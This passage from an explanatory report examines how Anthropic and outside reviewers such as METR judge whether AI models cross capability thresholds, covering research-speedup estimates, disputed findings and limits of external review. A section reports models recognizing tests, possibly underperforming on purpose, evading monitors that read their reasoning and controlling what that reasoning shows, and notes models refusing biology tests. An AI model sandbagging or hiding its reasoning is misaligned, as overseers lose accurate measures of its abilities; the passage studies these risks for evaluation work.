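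Cotra also explains why doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Suppose better methods normally provide 60% of progress and growing training compute provides 40%. For the total to double while compute grows as before, methods have to contribute 160 percentage points of the original total instead of 60, or about 2.7 times as much. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, so that progress in methods rises with the square root of each, labor has to become about 7 times (2.7 × 2.7) as productive. Cotra's own range is 4 to 9 times, rising to perhaps 10 because new ideas get harder to find.

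Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which fits this estimate but is weak support for it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey offered little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and because people find it hard to judge their own speedup. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion about automated research.

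Anthropic kept to its finding in November, when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 a few days after METR published its estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepts the company's judgment on biological weapons but objects to the one on AI research. He also complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by feel, without saying what result would have counted as crossing the threshold. The complaint is fair for CB-2 and for replacing researchers, where the policy has no numerical test. The policy does set a number for dramatic acceleration, and the dispute there is about how to measure the pace and how much of the change to credit to AI.

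Measurements may not soon settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Models that recognize tests

All these judgments assume that a model does its best when tested. Developers could deliberately make a model underperform, or a model might underperform on its own if it recognizes the test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, reports more signs than before that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

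A model can recognize a test and still perform as well as it can, and Anthropic's monitoring found no case in which Mythos 5.1 deliberately underperformed. But evaluators often look for deliberate underperformance by reading the model's written reasoning, and this method is becoming less reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what its reasoning shows.

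Underperformance on tests mainly weakens the case that a model is below a threshold. A model that completes a dangerous task without cheating has the ability, whether or not it knew it was being tested, but a model that fails may have lacked the ability or held back. Holding back could also hide an upward bend in the index, because progress would look slower if newer models held back more than older ones.

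Models trained to refuse dangerous requests sometimes refuse biology tests, which lowers their scores. Anthropic therefore took several of Mythos 5.1's scores from an earlier version without that training, though that version also refused occasionally.

### The developer as judge

Anthropic writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed one, even though a finding that it has crossed could delay a release or add costs. It can also redefine a threshold as its models approach it, as it did with the AI research threshold in 2026. Still, it has sometimes chosen the less convenient option. It applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4 without proof that they were needed, and in February 2026 it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had found that the model did not require one.

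*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Opus 4 under ASL-3, it announced that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4, but its policy still did not publicly define that level. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

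External review has grown, but Anthropic largely controls its terms. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, has been able to request external reviews of risk reports and must approve the reviewers. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or redacted the text, but did neither. For the assessment of AI research, METR secured the right to disclose that redactions had been made. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers can therefore check the 1.9 on the index against the public reasoning, but must rely on METR's account for much of the rest.
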